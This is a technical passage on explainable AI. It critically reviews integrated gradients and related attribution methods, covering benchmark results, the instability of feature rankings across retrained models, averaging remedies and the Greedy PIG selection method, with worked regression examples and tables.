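*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) reports results for integrated gradients on tabular data. Katakam generated 5,000 rows with 20 features and three classes. Only the first five or six features affect the class, and the rest are noise. Three known formulas, one per class, score each row, and the class with the highest score after a little random noise is added becomes the label. The right answer is each feature's contribution to the winning formula. Katakam took absolute values and divided them by their sum, so the signs are lost here too.

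AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, a version of input × gradient that first filters out directions in which the network's gradients are usually small. The table gives the average rank correlation with the true contributions and, in brackets, the share of importance on noise features. That share would be 70% to 75% if a method spread its importance evenly.

| Method | Linear formulas | Few non-linear terms | Interactions |
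|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 (7%) | 0.52 (24%) | 0.53 (40%) |
| SHAP | 0.64 (16%) | 0.51 (41%) | 0.47 (50%) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 (25%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.43 (53%) |
| Input × gradient | 0.52 (30%) | 0.40 (46%) | 0.43 (54%) |
| LIME | 0.70 (17%) | 0.36 (62%) | 0.23 (63%) |

Katakam did not vary the correlation between features, so these results are useful mainly as a comparison. Integrated gradients can assign half of its importance to irrelevant features even without added correlation. If a benchmark shows such errors on correlated data, researchers need to test an uncorrelated version before they can attribute the errors to correlation.

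These may not all be errors, either. On the two non-linear tasks, the networks got every training example right but only about 85% of the test examples. Katakam attributes the gap to random noise in the labels. But a network that fits every noisy label has memorised some of that noise, and it may have used the irrelevant features to do so. If so, a method that gives those features credit describes the network correctly, and a method that filters them out scores better by describing the network less accurately.

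The non-linear tasks also use input × gradient to define the right answer, which puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage. One of the formulas is x₂x₃ + x₄. When all three features equal 1, input × gradient gives each of them a score of 1, or a third of the total. Integrated gradients splits the product equally between x₂ and x₃, so the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and x₄ gets half of the total. Integrated gradients would therefore lose points on the benchmark even if the network had learned the formula perfectly.

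### Association or contribution

The same scores can pass one kind of benchmark and fail the other. The table shows the results under both standards for the interference example and for the target 0.6x₁ with a copied feature, at an input of (1, 1).

| Example | Integrated gradients | If association counts | If contribution to the generating function counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | 4 and −3 | Wrong: x₂ is unrelated to the target | Right |
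| Copied feature | 0.3 and 0.3 | Right: both are related to the target | Wrong: should be 0.6 and 0 |

The covariance approach, by contrast, would pass the association test in both examples. But in the first, it gives x₂ a score of zero for every input, so it does not reflect the 3 that the formula subtracts.

In the copied-feature example, the scores of 0.3 and 0.3 are also exactly correct for the trained model. Krell and colleagues and Katakam both compare the scores with the function that generated the data, so a poor result can mean either that the method described the network wrongly or that the network learned a different function. Krell and colleagues address this by adding the deletion test and training on up to a million maps. Katakam leaves out the rows the network misclassified, but a network can also classify a row correctly without having learned the data-generating function.

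The true contributions also depend on the baseline. In the ocean benchmark, the baseline is zero, which means normal temperatures everywhere. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends a baseline that represents a physically meaningful neutral state. It also warns against treating good predictions from the top-ranked features as proof that a method found the right mechanism. If the features left out are correlated with those kept, the predictions can stay good even if it didn't.

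The association standard has the same trouble with the XOR problem of Clark, Wilming and Haufe as with the two coin tosses. No single pixel is associated with the class, so every pixel would be unimportant by the definition in the 2021 benchmark. The researchers still count the pixels of the shapes as important because those pixels are related to the class by construction. That choice is sensible, but it isn't equivalent to the 2021 definition, although the researchers say it is.

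A small example from Gjølbye and colleagues has the same difficulty. Let s₁, s₂ and d be independent with mean zero, and let the features be x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class is the sign of s₁s₂, which a model can recover by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). They call x₃ a suppressor because it has no association with the class by itself, although the same is true of x₁ and x₂. For s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 3, the product is 2, and integrated gradients gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ prediction scores of 4, −0.5 and −1.5. The suppressor's score is therefore larger in absolute value than that of x₂.

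None of these benchmarks tested fit scores, which would do better by the association standard. In a least-squares version of the 2021 benchmark, pixels in the upper right corner would score zero apart from sampling error. Pixels with signal could still get low or negative scores, as the number of rooms did.

Suppose the target in the example with s₁ and s₂ is their product s₁s₂, and s₁ and s₂ each have variance 1. When all the masks equal t, the model outputs t²s₁s₂, so its error is proportional to s₁s₂. Switching x₃ on slightly further changes the output in proportion to d(s₁ − s₂). On average, this change neither increases nor reduces the error, because d is independent of s₁ and s₂ and averages zero, so the fit score of x₃ is zero. The gradient for x₁ averages 2t(1 − t²) over the data, which integrates to a fit score of 1/2, and x₂ has the same score. Fit scores therefore credit the two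 features that carry the signal and not the suppressor, even though none of the three is associated with the target by itself.

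## Retraining the same model: rankings of correlated features that change

The ocean networks of Krell and colleagues differed only in their random starting weights, but their score maps sometimes conflicted. This can also happen when a company retrains a model every month, or when two research groups fit the same kind of model to the same data. The ranking of the features may change even when the predictions barely do. In May 2026, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can fully avoid this problem once equally good models put two features in different orders.

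### A ranking that has to suit every model

The theorem concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, which is a non-negative number such as its average absolute score over a dataset. It sets three requirements for a ranking of features. The ranking must match every model, so that one feature ranks above another whenever it has higher importance in that model. The ranking must also be the same for all models and order every pair of features without ties.

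Suppose two models rank features j and k in opposite orders. A ranking that decides every pair has to put one of them first, say j. Because the ranking is the same for all models, it doesn't match the model in which k is more important. Putting k first fails for the other model in the same way, which completes the proof.

The three researchers also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The only assumption in the core theorem is that the two models disagree. Some of the full Lean project's 305 theorems rest on as many as 16 further axioms. While translating the original axioms into Lean, the researchers found two logical inconsistencies that they had missed on paper.

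The proof is short because the theorem assumes most of what it needs, which is that equally good models rank the two features in opposite orders. Its definition of importance includes the size of integrated-gradients scores, so the theorem applies to integrated gradients whenever this premise holds. For exact copies of a feature, the premise holds if training can return coefficients of 1.0 and −0.4 in one run and −0.4 and 1.0 in another. It fails if training always returns the minimum-norm solution, because the copies are then equally important in every model.

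### Equal importance and correlation

*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that the premise holds for any two positively correlated features that play the same role in the data, if training is random and favours neither. Each feature should then rank first half the time, if the two never tie exactly. The paper acknowledges that its argument against exact ties is informal. The argument for an even split also doesn't really depend on correlation. Two uncorrelated features with equal effects also swap places half the time when we refit a model to fresh data, because chance determines which one looks stronger.

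Correlation matters more when the effects are unequal. Suppose a regression has 1,000 rows, errors with a standard deviation of 0.8, and two standardised features with true coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4. With error variance σ², n rows and correlation ρ, the difference between the estimated coefficients has variance 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)). If the features are uncorrelated, estimates from a fresh dataset rank them in the wrong order about 0.3% of the time. This rises to 19% at a correlation of 0.9 and 39% at 0.99. The root mean square prediction score of a standardised feature is the absolute value of its coefficient, so a ranking by integrated gradients is wrong at the same rates. Refitting by least squares on the same dataset gives the same coefficients, so the ranking doesn't change.

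The paper's simulations with boosted trees follow a similar pattern. Their main measure is the flip rate, or how often two features change order between trained models. It is about 50% if the order is random. When two features had equal effects, the flip rate was about 50% at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.99. When the effects differed by 0.2, the rate was zero at correlations of 0.5 and 0.7, 19% at 0.8 and 48% at 0.9. But a second table gives a flip rate of zero for the same difference at a correlation of 0.9, so it is unclear at what correlation flips begin.

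### Claims that need more assumptions

For boosted trees, the paper also derives how unequally a model treats equally useful features. The feature the first tree happens to choose should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others in its group. This formula assumes that importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on a feature, and assumes particular values for these split counts. At a correlation of 0.95 it predicts a ratio of 10.3, but the measured ratios of split counts were between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. A correction for one-split trees improves the fit, and the paper describes its quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. Lean can confirm that the ratio follows from the axioms, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them.

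The claim about the lasso is wrong as stated. According to the paper, the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, so the ratio of importances is infinite at any positive correlation. A small example disproves this. Take two standardised features with a correlation ρ below 1, each with a correlation of c with the target. Let the lasso minimise half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of absolute coefficients, with λ smaller than c. If both coefficients are positive, the minimum satisfies

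b₁ + ρb₂ = c − λ
ρb₁ + b₂ = c − λ

and the solution is b₁ = b₂ = (c − λ)/(1 + ρ). There is no other solution, because the squared error is strictly convex when ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.9, c = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, both features stay in the model with coefficients of 0.26, and their importances are equal.

The lasso drops one of two features when the correlation ρ between them is high enough. If their correlations with the target are c₁ and a slightly smaller c₂, both above the penalty λ, the lasso drops the second feature when c₂ − λ ≤ ρ(c₁ − λ). With c₁ = 0.6, c₂ = 0.58 and λ = 0.1, it keeps both features as long as ρ is below 0.96. This is why the lasso often keeps just one of several nearly identical genes but can keep two moderately correlated ones.

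### Retraining on tumour data

The most detailed experiments in *The Attribution Impossibility* use the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which cover 569 tumours and 30 features, such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei. The researchers trained 50 boosted-tree models and ranked the features by their average absolute TreeSHAP scores. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but differ clearly in importance, and their flip rate was only 2%.

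The table counts a pair of features as unstable if its flip rate is above 10%.

| Models and scores | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, a new data split for each model, TreeSHAP | 162 (37%) |
| Boosted trees, the same data for all models, TreeSHAP | 102 (23%) |
| Boosted trees, permutation importance | 396 (91%) |
| 20 neural networks, KernelSHAP | 380 (87%) |
| One neural network, KernelSHAP repeated 20 times | 47 (11%) |

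The first row reflects two causes of instability, because the models differed in both their data and their random seeds. With the data fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell to about 63% of the first row's count. The remaining flips came from the random choice of training rows for each tree. With all random sampling switched off, the 50 models gave identical rankings.

The neural networks were less stable than the trees, although the perimeter and area pair had a slightly lower flip rate of 40%. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, which could cause flips by itself. To measure this, the researchers recomputed one network's scores with 20 different sets of 50 background rows. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, and 4% with 200 rows, so most of the flips came from differences between the networks. But they report the fixed-data test only for boosted trees, so differences in the data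 may account for part of the 87%.

Permutation importance gave even more unstable pairs, 91% of the total. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under TreeSHAP in this comparison, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, and the paper concludes that correlation drives the instability. This is weak evidence, because with a rate of 91% we would expect an overlap of about 164 by chance. The flip rates under the two methods have a correlation of 0.46, but two unimportant features with nearly equal scores would also swap places under both methods.

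Strong correlation cannot explain most of the flips. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, reports only 21 pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.9. So hundreds of the pairs that were unstable in the neural networks must have had weaker correlations.

*The Attribution Impossibility* surveys 77 public datasets, with 20 boosted-tree models for each. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the others, which have more pairs and so more chances for one to be unstable. The survey covered only correlated pairs, so it doesn't show whether uncorrelated pairs flip less often. In loan data from Lending Club, even features with correlations of up to 0.86 never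 became unstable, because their importances were far apart.

None of these experiments used integrated gradients. The closest evidence is the test of neural networks with KernelSHAP. With a fixed baseline, integrated gradients always gives the same scores for the same network, so it would avoid the sampling noise in the last row of the table, but its scores would still reflect differences between the networks.

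### Averaging over several models

The proposed remedy is to train several models independently, for example with different random seeds, and average each feature's importance over them. The ranking no longer has to order every pair of features. Interchangeable features have the same expected importance, so they should tie. For features whose expected importance differs, averaging over M models divides the variance of the importance by M, which makes their order more stable. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate within correlated groups was 18.7% for single models and 3.7% for averages of 25 models.

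Averaging doesn't create the ties, however. If two features are truly interchangeable, the difference between their averages is as likely to be positive as negative, however many models we average, so sorting by the averages will still put each feature first half the time. To remove these flips, we need a rule that declares a tie when the difference is small compared with its standard error, and the paper provides a test of this kind. Another method in the simulations left features unranked when their confidence intervals overlapped. It had a flip rate of 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

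The paper's summary gives flip rates below 1% with 25 models, but the rates on the tumour data are higher. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was 45% with single models, 45% with averages of 10, 30% with averages of 25 and zero with averages of 50. The zero means little, because there were only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. By the paper's formula, reducing this pair's flip rate to 5% takes about 120 models. Another table lists a maximum flip rate of 48% after averaging 25 models for each of three boosting programs.

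Averaged scores are also no longer the scores of the one model in use. With integrated gradients, averaging the signed prediction scores gives the exact scores of a model that averages all the predictions, because the gradient of an average of functions is the average of their gradients. Suppose the model in use gives two copies of a feature coefficients of 1.0 and −0.4, and a second model reverses them. On a row where the feature equals 1, each copy has an average score of 0.3, which is wrong for both models.

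The ranking can also depend on whether we average the scores before or after taking absolute values. Averaging the signed scores gives each copy 0.3, so a rival feature with a coefficient of 0.5 in both models would rank above the copies. Averaging the absolute scores gives each copy 0.7, which puts the rival below them. *The Attribution Impossibility* averages absolute values, while Caraker and colleagues average the signed scores row by row and then take absolute values. For debugging a deployed model, *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends reporting that model's own scores with a warning, next to the average. Averaging over 25 models also requires training them all, which takes little compute for small boosted trees but a lot for large neural networks.

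### Long chains of trees and independent models

Caraker and colleagues investigated why boosted trees are unstable. In boosting, each tree fits the errors left by earlier trees. If the first tree happens to choose one of several correlated features, the remaining errors may make later trees more likely to choose it again, and its advantage grows with every tree. Models trained independently would make different first choices, and averaging would cancel out the differences.

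The experiment used 5,000 generated rows with 50 features in ten groups of five. The target was a weighted sum of the ten group averages plus noise. The experiment compared scores from single models, including one with about 15,000 trees, with scores averaged over independent models. It was repeated 50 times with fresh data, and stability was measured as the average rank correlation between the resulting rankings.

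| Correlation within groups | Best of 30 tuned models | One very large model | Average over seeds | Average over varied models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

The single models became less stable at high correlations, while the averages stayed steady. Averaging over seeds worked as well as a more elaborate procedure that varied the models' settings and selected a diverse subset, which supports the idea that the models' independence is what matters. The very large model is weaker evidence because part of its instability may come from a poor fit. It was the least stable even when the features were uncorrelated, and at a correlation of 0.9 its prediction error was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the average over varied models.

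Changes in the order of features within a group barely affect the stability measure. If a method ordered the ten groups perfectly and shuffled the five features within each group at random, its rankings would still have an average correlation of 0.99. All the values in the table are lower, so features from different groups must also have changed places. This could happen if one feature received most of its group's credit and the others fell below features from weaker groups, much as copies of a feature can fall below a competing feature.

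In the same simulations, the averages were more accurate than the single models at high correlations. But Caraker and colleagues caution that they gave every feature in a group the same true importance, which matches their method's aim of spreading credit evenly. The accuracy results therefore don't show what averaging would do if only one feature in a group had an effect. The stability results don't have this problem, since they compare the rankings only with one another.

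The benefit varied widely on real data. With the tumour data split the same way each time, stability rose from 0.376 for the best tuned model to 0.862 with averaging over seeds and 0.925 with varied models. On California house prices, where the correlations are milder, it rose from 0.969 to 0.978 with varied models, which was not a statistically significant difference. Caraker and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that the choice of baseline could add variation to integrated gradients. Using the same baseline for every network would remove that source of variation.

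### Integrated gradients across five folds

Choi, Jo and Jeong (2026) compared integrated-gradients rankings from repeated training of a neural network in a brain-imaging study, *Limitations of MMSE in Cognitive Assessment*. They studied 268 people with normal scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. The network used age, sex, test score and brain volume relative to skull size to predict whether a separate clinical rating would nevertheless indicate impairment. The researchers trained it five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the people, and ranked the four inputs by their average absolute integrated-gradients scores. The average rank correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

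With only four inputs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, and swapping both the top pair and the bottom pair lowers it to 0.6, so an average of 0.64 is about what a couple of swaps would produce. Some swaps would have been likely even if the inputs were uncorrelated, because the test score and brain volume had nearly equal average importances (0.489 and 0.485), and each varied between folds by a standard deviation of almost 0.2.

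The data changed between folds as well. Any two training sets shared only about three quarters of their people, and only 21 of the 268 people (7.84%) had the impairment that the network was supposed to predict. Choi and colleagues suggest that the small sample and the rarity of impairment may have caused the variation. Correlation may have contributed too, because the brain shrinks with age, and they acknowledge that brain volume could be standing in for age. But they didn't retrain the network on fixed data or compare it with one whose inputs were uncorrelated, so we can't tell from the figure of 0.64 how much of the variation, if any, came from correlation.

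## Recomputing the scores after each selection: Greedy PIG

Averaging over retrained models makes a ranking steadier, but useful features can still get negative fit scores, and copies of a feature still share credit. Axiotis and colleagues instead keep one trained model and rerun integrated gradients on it. Their method, Greedy PIG (path integrated gradients), selects the top-scoring features, switches them fully on and scores the rest again. The new scores depend on what the remaining features add to the selected ones.

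### A short list instead of shares of a total

Integrated gradients divides a total among all the features. Axiotis and colleagues want a short list of features with which the trained model does almost as well as with all of them. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), a later paper that uses attribution to steer training, puts a similar aim into a formula. For an ordering of n features, let Sᵣ be the set of the first r. The best ordering maximises

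F(S₁) + F(S₂) + … + F(Sₙ)

where F(S) is the value of the explained quantity when only the features in S are on. An ordering therefore does well if it reaches a high value early. In the house-price regression, area alone changes the fit by 0.40, rooms alone change it by −0.35, and both together change it by 0.65. Putting area first gives a sum of 1.05, and putting rooms first gives 0.30.

Trying every ordering is impractical for more than a handful of features. A greedy algorithm instead adds the feature that most improves the result at each step and never removes one. Each step requires running the model once for every remaining feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so ordering them all greedily would take about 11 billion runs. Greedy PIG needs far fewer because one gradient covers all the remaining features.

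### The algorithm

1. Start with an empty selection S.
2. Draw a straight line from the mask in which only the features in S are on to the mask of all 1s, and average the gradient of g over T points on this line. The average for each unselected feature is its score in this round.
3. Add the z features with the top scores to S, and record their scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S is large enough.

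If z covers all the features, there is only one round, and the method is ordinary integrated gradients. Otherwise, there are several rounds, each requiring T gradients. Axiotis and colleagues also test the version that needs the least computation, with T = 1, which they call Sequential Gradient.

In linear regression, one gradient per round is enough if the algorithm takes it at the start of the line. Suppose the features in S are on and all the others have the mask value t. The model's error is then the full model's error plus 1 − t times the missing part of the prediction. Since the full model's errors have no linear relation with any feature, the gradient for an unselected feature i is

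2(1 − t) × bᵢ × (sum of ρᵢⱼbⱼ over all unselected features j)

The sum includes feature i itself, with ρᵢᵢ = 1. Averaging 2(1 − t) over the line gives 1, so the score in this round is

bᵢ × (sum of ρᵢⱼbⱼ over all unselected features j)

In the first round, the sum runs over all features and equals rᵢ by the normal equations, so the score is the usual fit score, bᵢrᵢ. In every round, the gradient at the start of the line is twice the score, so sorting the features by either gives the same order.

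### How the negative score disappears

In the house-price regression, Greedy PIG selects area first and switches it fully on. Integrated gradients had split the interaction between area and rooms equally, but it now counts entirely towards rooms. This raises the score for rooms from −0.05 to 0.25, which equals the marginal gain from adding rooms once area is selected.

A feature's score differs from its marginal gain only because of its interactions with other unselected features. Each selection removes some of these interactions, and the last feature has none left, so its score equals its marginal gain.

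In least squares, if Greedy PIG selects the one feature with the largest score in each round, that feature's score is never negative. By the formula above, the scores of all the unselected features add up to the sum of bᵢbⱼρᵢⱼ over all unselected i and j, which is the variance of the missing part of the prediction. A variance is never negative, so the scores cannot all be negative, and the largest is at least zero.

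The guarantee does not hold when Greedy PIG selects several features in a round. With z = 2, it selects area and rooms together in the first round and records their original scores of 0.70 and −0.05.

Ranking by absolute value, as Axiotis and colleagues did in their experiments, breaks it too. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and correlations of 0.67 and 0.5 with the target. Their coefficients are 2 and −1.4, and their fit scores are 1.34 and −0.70. If the table also contains a copy of the first feature, the minimum-norm solution splits the coefficient equally between the two copies, so each has a fit score of 0.67. The second feature then ranks first by absolute value, even though switching it on alone changes the fit by −3.36.

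Outside least squares, even the largest score can be negative. By completeness, the scores in each round add up to the result with all features minus the result with only the selected features. If an image network gives a class a probability of 0.9 from the selected pixels and 0.8 from the whole image, the remaining scores add up to −0.1, and all of them may be negative.

A feature with a positive score can still worsen the fit when it is selected. In least squares, a feature's marginal gain is twice its score, minus bᵢ². In the earlier example with coefficients of 1 and −0.8, the first feature has the higher score, 0.40, but selecting it changes the fit by −0.20. The second feature then scores 0.64, and selecting it brings the total change to 0.44.

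Greedy PIG also doesn't change the prediction scores of a linear model. Features don't interact in the model's output, so the output's gradient is the same in every round. The interference sensor with a prediction score of −3 still scores −3 after Greedy PIG selects the other sensor.

### Scores that no longer add up

For the house prices, Greedy PIG records 0.70 for area and 0.25 for rooms. These add up to 0.95, but the fit changes by only 0.65. The scores within each round are complete, but the list combines scores from different rounds. The score for area includes half of the interaction (0.30), and the later score for rooms includes all of it (0.60), so the list includes half of the interaction twice.

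In any least-squares model with one selection per round, the recorded scores add up to

½ × (R² + sum of the squared coefficients)

Each squared coefficient enters the total once, when Greedy PIG selects that feature. Each pair of features contributes bᵢbⱼρᵢⱼ once, when Greedy PIG selects the first of the two, whereas R² contains it twice. The order of selection doesn't affect the total, so a better order wouldn't restore completeness. The total is too high if the interactions improve the fit overall, and too low if they reduce it.

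The table shows Greedy PIG applied to the examples from earlier sections, with one selection per round. The last row uses the maximum over six copies, with the gradient divided evenly among the tied copies.

| Features in order of selection | Scores in the first round | Greedy PIG scores | Sum | Change in fit at each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, rooms | 0.70, −0.05 | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.65 |
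| Main sensor, interference sensor | 1, 0 | 1, 9 | 10 | −8, 9 | 1 |
| B, copy of A, copy of A | 0.25, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.18, 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Copy of A (coefficient 1.0), B, copy of A (−0.4) | 0.60, 0.25, −0.24 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.16 | 1.01 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Rival, one of six copies, the other five | 0.15, 0.133, 0.133 each | 0.15, 0.133, 0 each | 0.28 | 0.15, 0.80, 0 each | 0.95 |

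The mismatch is most extreme in the sensor example. The interference sensor's fit score rises from 0 in the first round to 9 in the second, because by then the main sensor is adding nine units of interference variance to the prediction. Scores of 9 and 1 from different rounds have different starting points, so they don't mean that the interference sensor is nine times as important. Only the order of selection can be safely read from the list.

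Someone who needs parts that add up can instead record the change in fit at each step, which takes one extra evaluation per round. This restores completeness, because each step starts where the last one ended and the changes therefore always sum to the total. But the values can again be negative, like the −8 for the main sensor.

### Copies after the first selection

Greedy PIG works best on copies that satisfy the redundancy lemma. Once it has selected one copy, the others score zero, so the remaining top places go to other features.

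The first round is still ordinary integrated gradients, however, so the first choice can be wrong. In the example with six copies, Greedy PIG selects the rival first, so a user who wants only one feature gets the weaker one. The copy it selects next also keeps its diluted score of 0.133.

In the linear model with two equal copies of A, Greedy PIG still selects B first, with a score of 0.25, then one copy of A with 0.18 and the other with 0.09. The second copy has a nonzero score even after the first is selected because the trained model reaches its full fit only with both copies.

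A greedy algorithm that used actual changes in fit would pick a copy of A first, because the copy adds 0.27 by itself and B adds 0.25. Integrated gradients ranks the copy lower because its score averages the 0.27 with the 0.09 the copy would add if selected last. With three copies, each would add only 0.20 by itself, so the greedy algorithm would also pick B first. As long as the coefficients stay fixed, enough copies will always lower A's rank.

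Orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method for regression, solves the problem by refitting the model to the selected features after each step. It then picks the feature most strongly correlated with the remaining error. It first picks a copy of A, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. Refitting gives that copy a coefficient of 0.6, which leaves the error uncorrelated with the other copy, so the method picks B next.

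Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues at Google (2022) developed a similar method for neural networks in *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection*. They give the unselected features competing trainable weights and, after each stage of training, select the feature with the largest weight. They prove that a simplified version is equivalent to orthogonal matching pursuit in linear regression. The full method trains a new model for every selected feature, but in practice they train one model and select a feature at intervals. Greedy PIG needs no training, so it can also explain a model someone else trained.

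### When greedy selection has a guarantee

A function is submodular if a feature's marginal gain never grows as the set it joins gets larger. If the gains are also never negative, greedily choosing k features achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with any k features. The house-price example is not submodular, because adding rooms first gives a gain of −0.35, while adding it after area gives 0.25.

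With fixed coefficients, adding feature j to the set lowers the gain of feature i by 2bᵢbⱼρᵢⱼ. The fit is therefore submodular exactly when bᵢbⱼρᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair. Each fit score is a square plus a sum of these products, so no score can be negative when the fit is submodular, and the classical guarantee covers only models with no negative fit scores.

Greedy PIG has a weaker guarantee in those models because it ranks features by scores instead of gains. When all the products are at least zero, a feature's gain is between one and two times its score. The selected feature's gain is therefore at least half the largest available gain, which lowers the guarantee from 63% to 1 − 1/√e, or 39%.

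For refitted models, the corresponding condition is that the data contain no suppressors. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) calls this condition "rather strong". *Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) points out that suppression makes it harder for a selection algorithm to find an important feature. In *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced the submodularity ratio γ, which measures how far the data depart from the condition. It is the smallest ratio, over the possible sets, of the sum of the features' separate gains to their joint gain. For the house prices, γ is (0.49 + 0.01)/0.65 = 0.77.

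*Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory beyond linear regression. Ranking every feature once by its separate gain guarantees only γ/k of the best value for k features, while greedy selection with refitting guarantees 1 − e^(−γ). For two features and γ = 0.77, the guarantees are 38% and 54%. These bounds favour recomputing after each selection, but they rely on refitting, so they don't apply to Greedy PIG.

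Elenberg and colleagues ran a simulation with 600 rows and 200 features, 50 of them relevant. Refitted greedy selection did slightly better than orthogonal matching pursuit, and one-shot ranking did worse than both. Neighbouring features had a correlation of only 0.3 by the settings they give, though they describe the features as heavily correlated. They didn't vary this correlation.

Their paper also contains an example in which refitting fails but Greedy PIG happens to succeed. Three features have correlations of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with the target. The first two have a correlation of 0.995 with each other, and together they predict the target perfectly. Refitted selection starts with the third feature, adds the second and explains 5% of the target. The full model already has the perfect combination, with coefficients of −9.95, 10 and 0. Greedy PIG uses these coefficients, so it starts with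 the second feature, which has a score of 1. This changes the fit by −98, making it far worse than with no features. Greedy PIG then adds the first feature, which has a score of 99.

Greedy PIG can therefore find pairs of features that refitted selection misses, but its shorter lists may be useless without retraining. Refitted selection may never reach the right feature set, although it gets the best performance it can from each set it does reach.

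### Experiments on images

Axiotis and colleagues tested Greedy PIG mainly on images, using the object-recognition network MobileNetV2 and 1,466 random pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection. The baseline was a grey picture, and the explained quantity was the probability that the network gives to its top class. They added pixel values to the grey picture, starting with the most important, and plotted the median probability against the number of values added. The area under this curve is high if the network needs only a few pixels to recognise the class.

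They also used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the probabilities of all the classes were from those for the full picture. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Method | Area under the probability curve (higher is better) | Area under the KL curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy PIG | 0.8486 | 0.6655 |
| SmoothGrad version | 0.4433 | 1.1366 |
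| Integrated gradients | 0.2639 | 2.0812 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.2623 | 2.0644 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.1903 | 2.0812 |

SmoothGrad averages the scores over noisy versions of the picture. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduced a path that first moves the pixels with the smallest gradients. The blur version of integrated gradients starts from a blurred picture. It has the same KL area as integrated gradients to four decimal places, although their probability areas differ, so one of the KL values may be a misprint. Axiotis and colleagues also ran the comparison on a second network, ResNet50.

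Greedy PIG, integrated gradients and the guided version each used 2,000 gradients, so the amount of computation doesn't explain the gap. Greedy PIG split its gradients into 100 rounds of 20. If those rounds covered the whole picture, each selected about 1,500 pixel values on average. The proof covers one selection at a time, so it doesn't apply here. Greedy PIG can still select strongly correlated neighbours in the same round.

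The metric favours Greedy PIG because the method selects pixels that raise the class probability against a grey background, which is what the curve measures. Integrated gradients divides the final probability among the pixels and is not designed to give partial pictures a high probability. A large advantage for Greedy PIG shows that its search works, but is weak evidence that the selected pixels explain the original decision. Axiotis and colleagues note that when the network classifies a picture with low confidence, a subset of the pixels can produce a much more confident output than the whole picture.

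The curve also differs from the one it is based on. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) started from a blurred picture, sharpened the important areas and plotted the probability against the compressed size of the result. Scattered pixels compress badly, so they count for more under this measure than in a simple pixel count. The network's partly blurred inputs also look more like photographs than a few coloured dots on grey do.

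Ranking by absolute value may have worsened the other methods' results. A pixel with a strongly negative score lowers the probability of the class, but this ranking adds it early. In the interference example with y = −1 and d = 3, the prediction scores are 2 and −3. Adding the larger absolute score first takes the output from 0 to −3 and then −1, while adding the larger signed score first takes it to 2 and then −1. Greedy PIG also uses absolute values, but unlike a one-shot ranking, it can respond to a bad choice in later rounds. Repeating the comparison with signed scores would take little compute and would show how much of the gap is due to ranking by absolute value.

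Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how little one can learn about an explanation from such measures. They measured how much confidence a text classifier keeps when it sees only the highlighted words, and how much it loses without them. They then gave each classifier a detector that recognises whether words are missing and sets the confidence accordingly. On film reviews, the detector increased the loss of confidence from 0.26 to 0.83 when the words highlighted by integrated gradients were removed, and from 0.01 to 0.65 when randomly chosen words were removed. The highlighted words and the predictions on complete reviews stayed the same.

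The other measure, which is more similar to the curve for Greedy PIG, was harder to inflate. For integrated gradients, it barely changed on film reviews and rose from 0 to 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. Unlike Axiotis and colleagues, Hsia and colleagues also changed the model. But both experiments depend on how a model reacts to inputs with most of their content missing, which its training usually doesn't determine.

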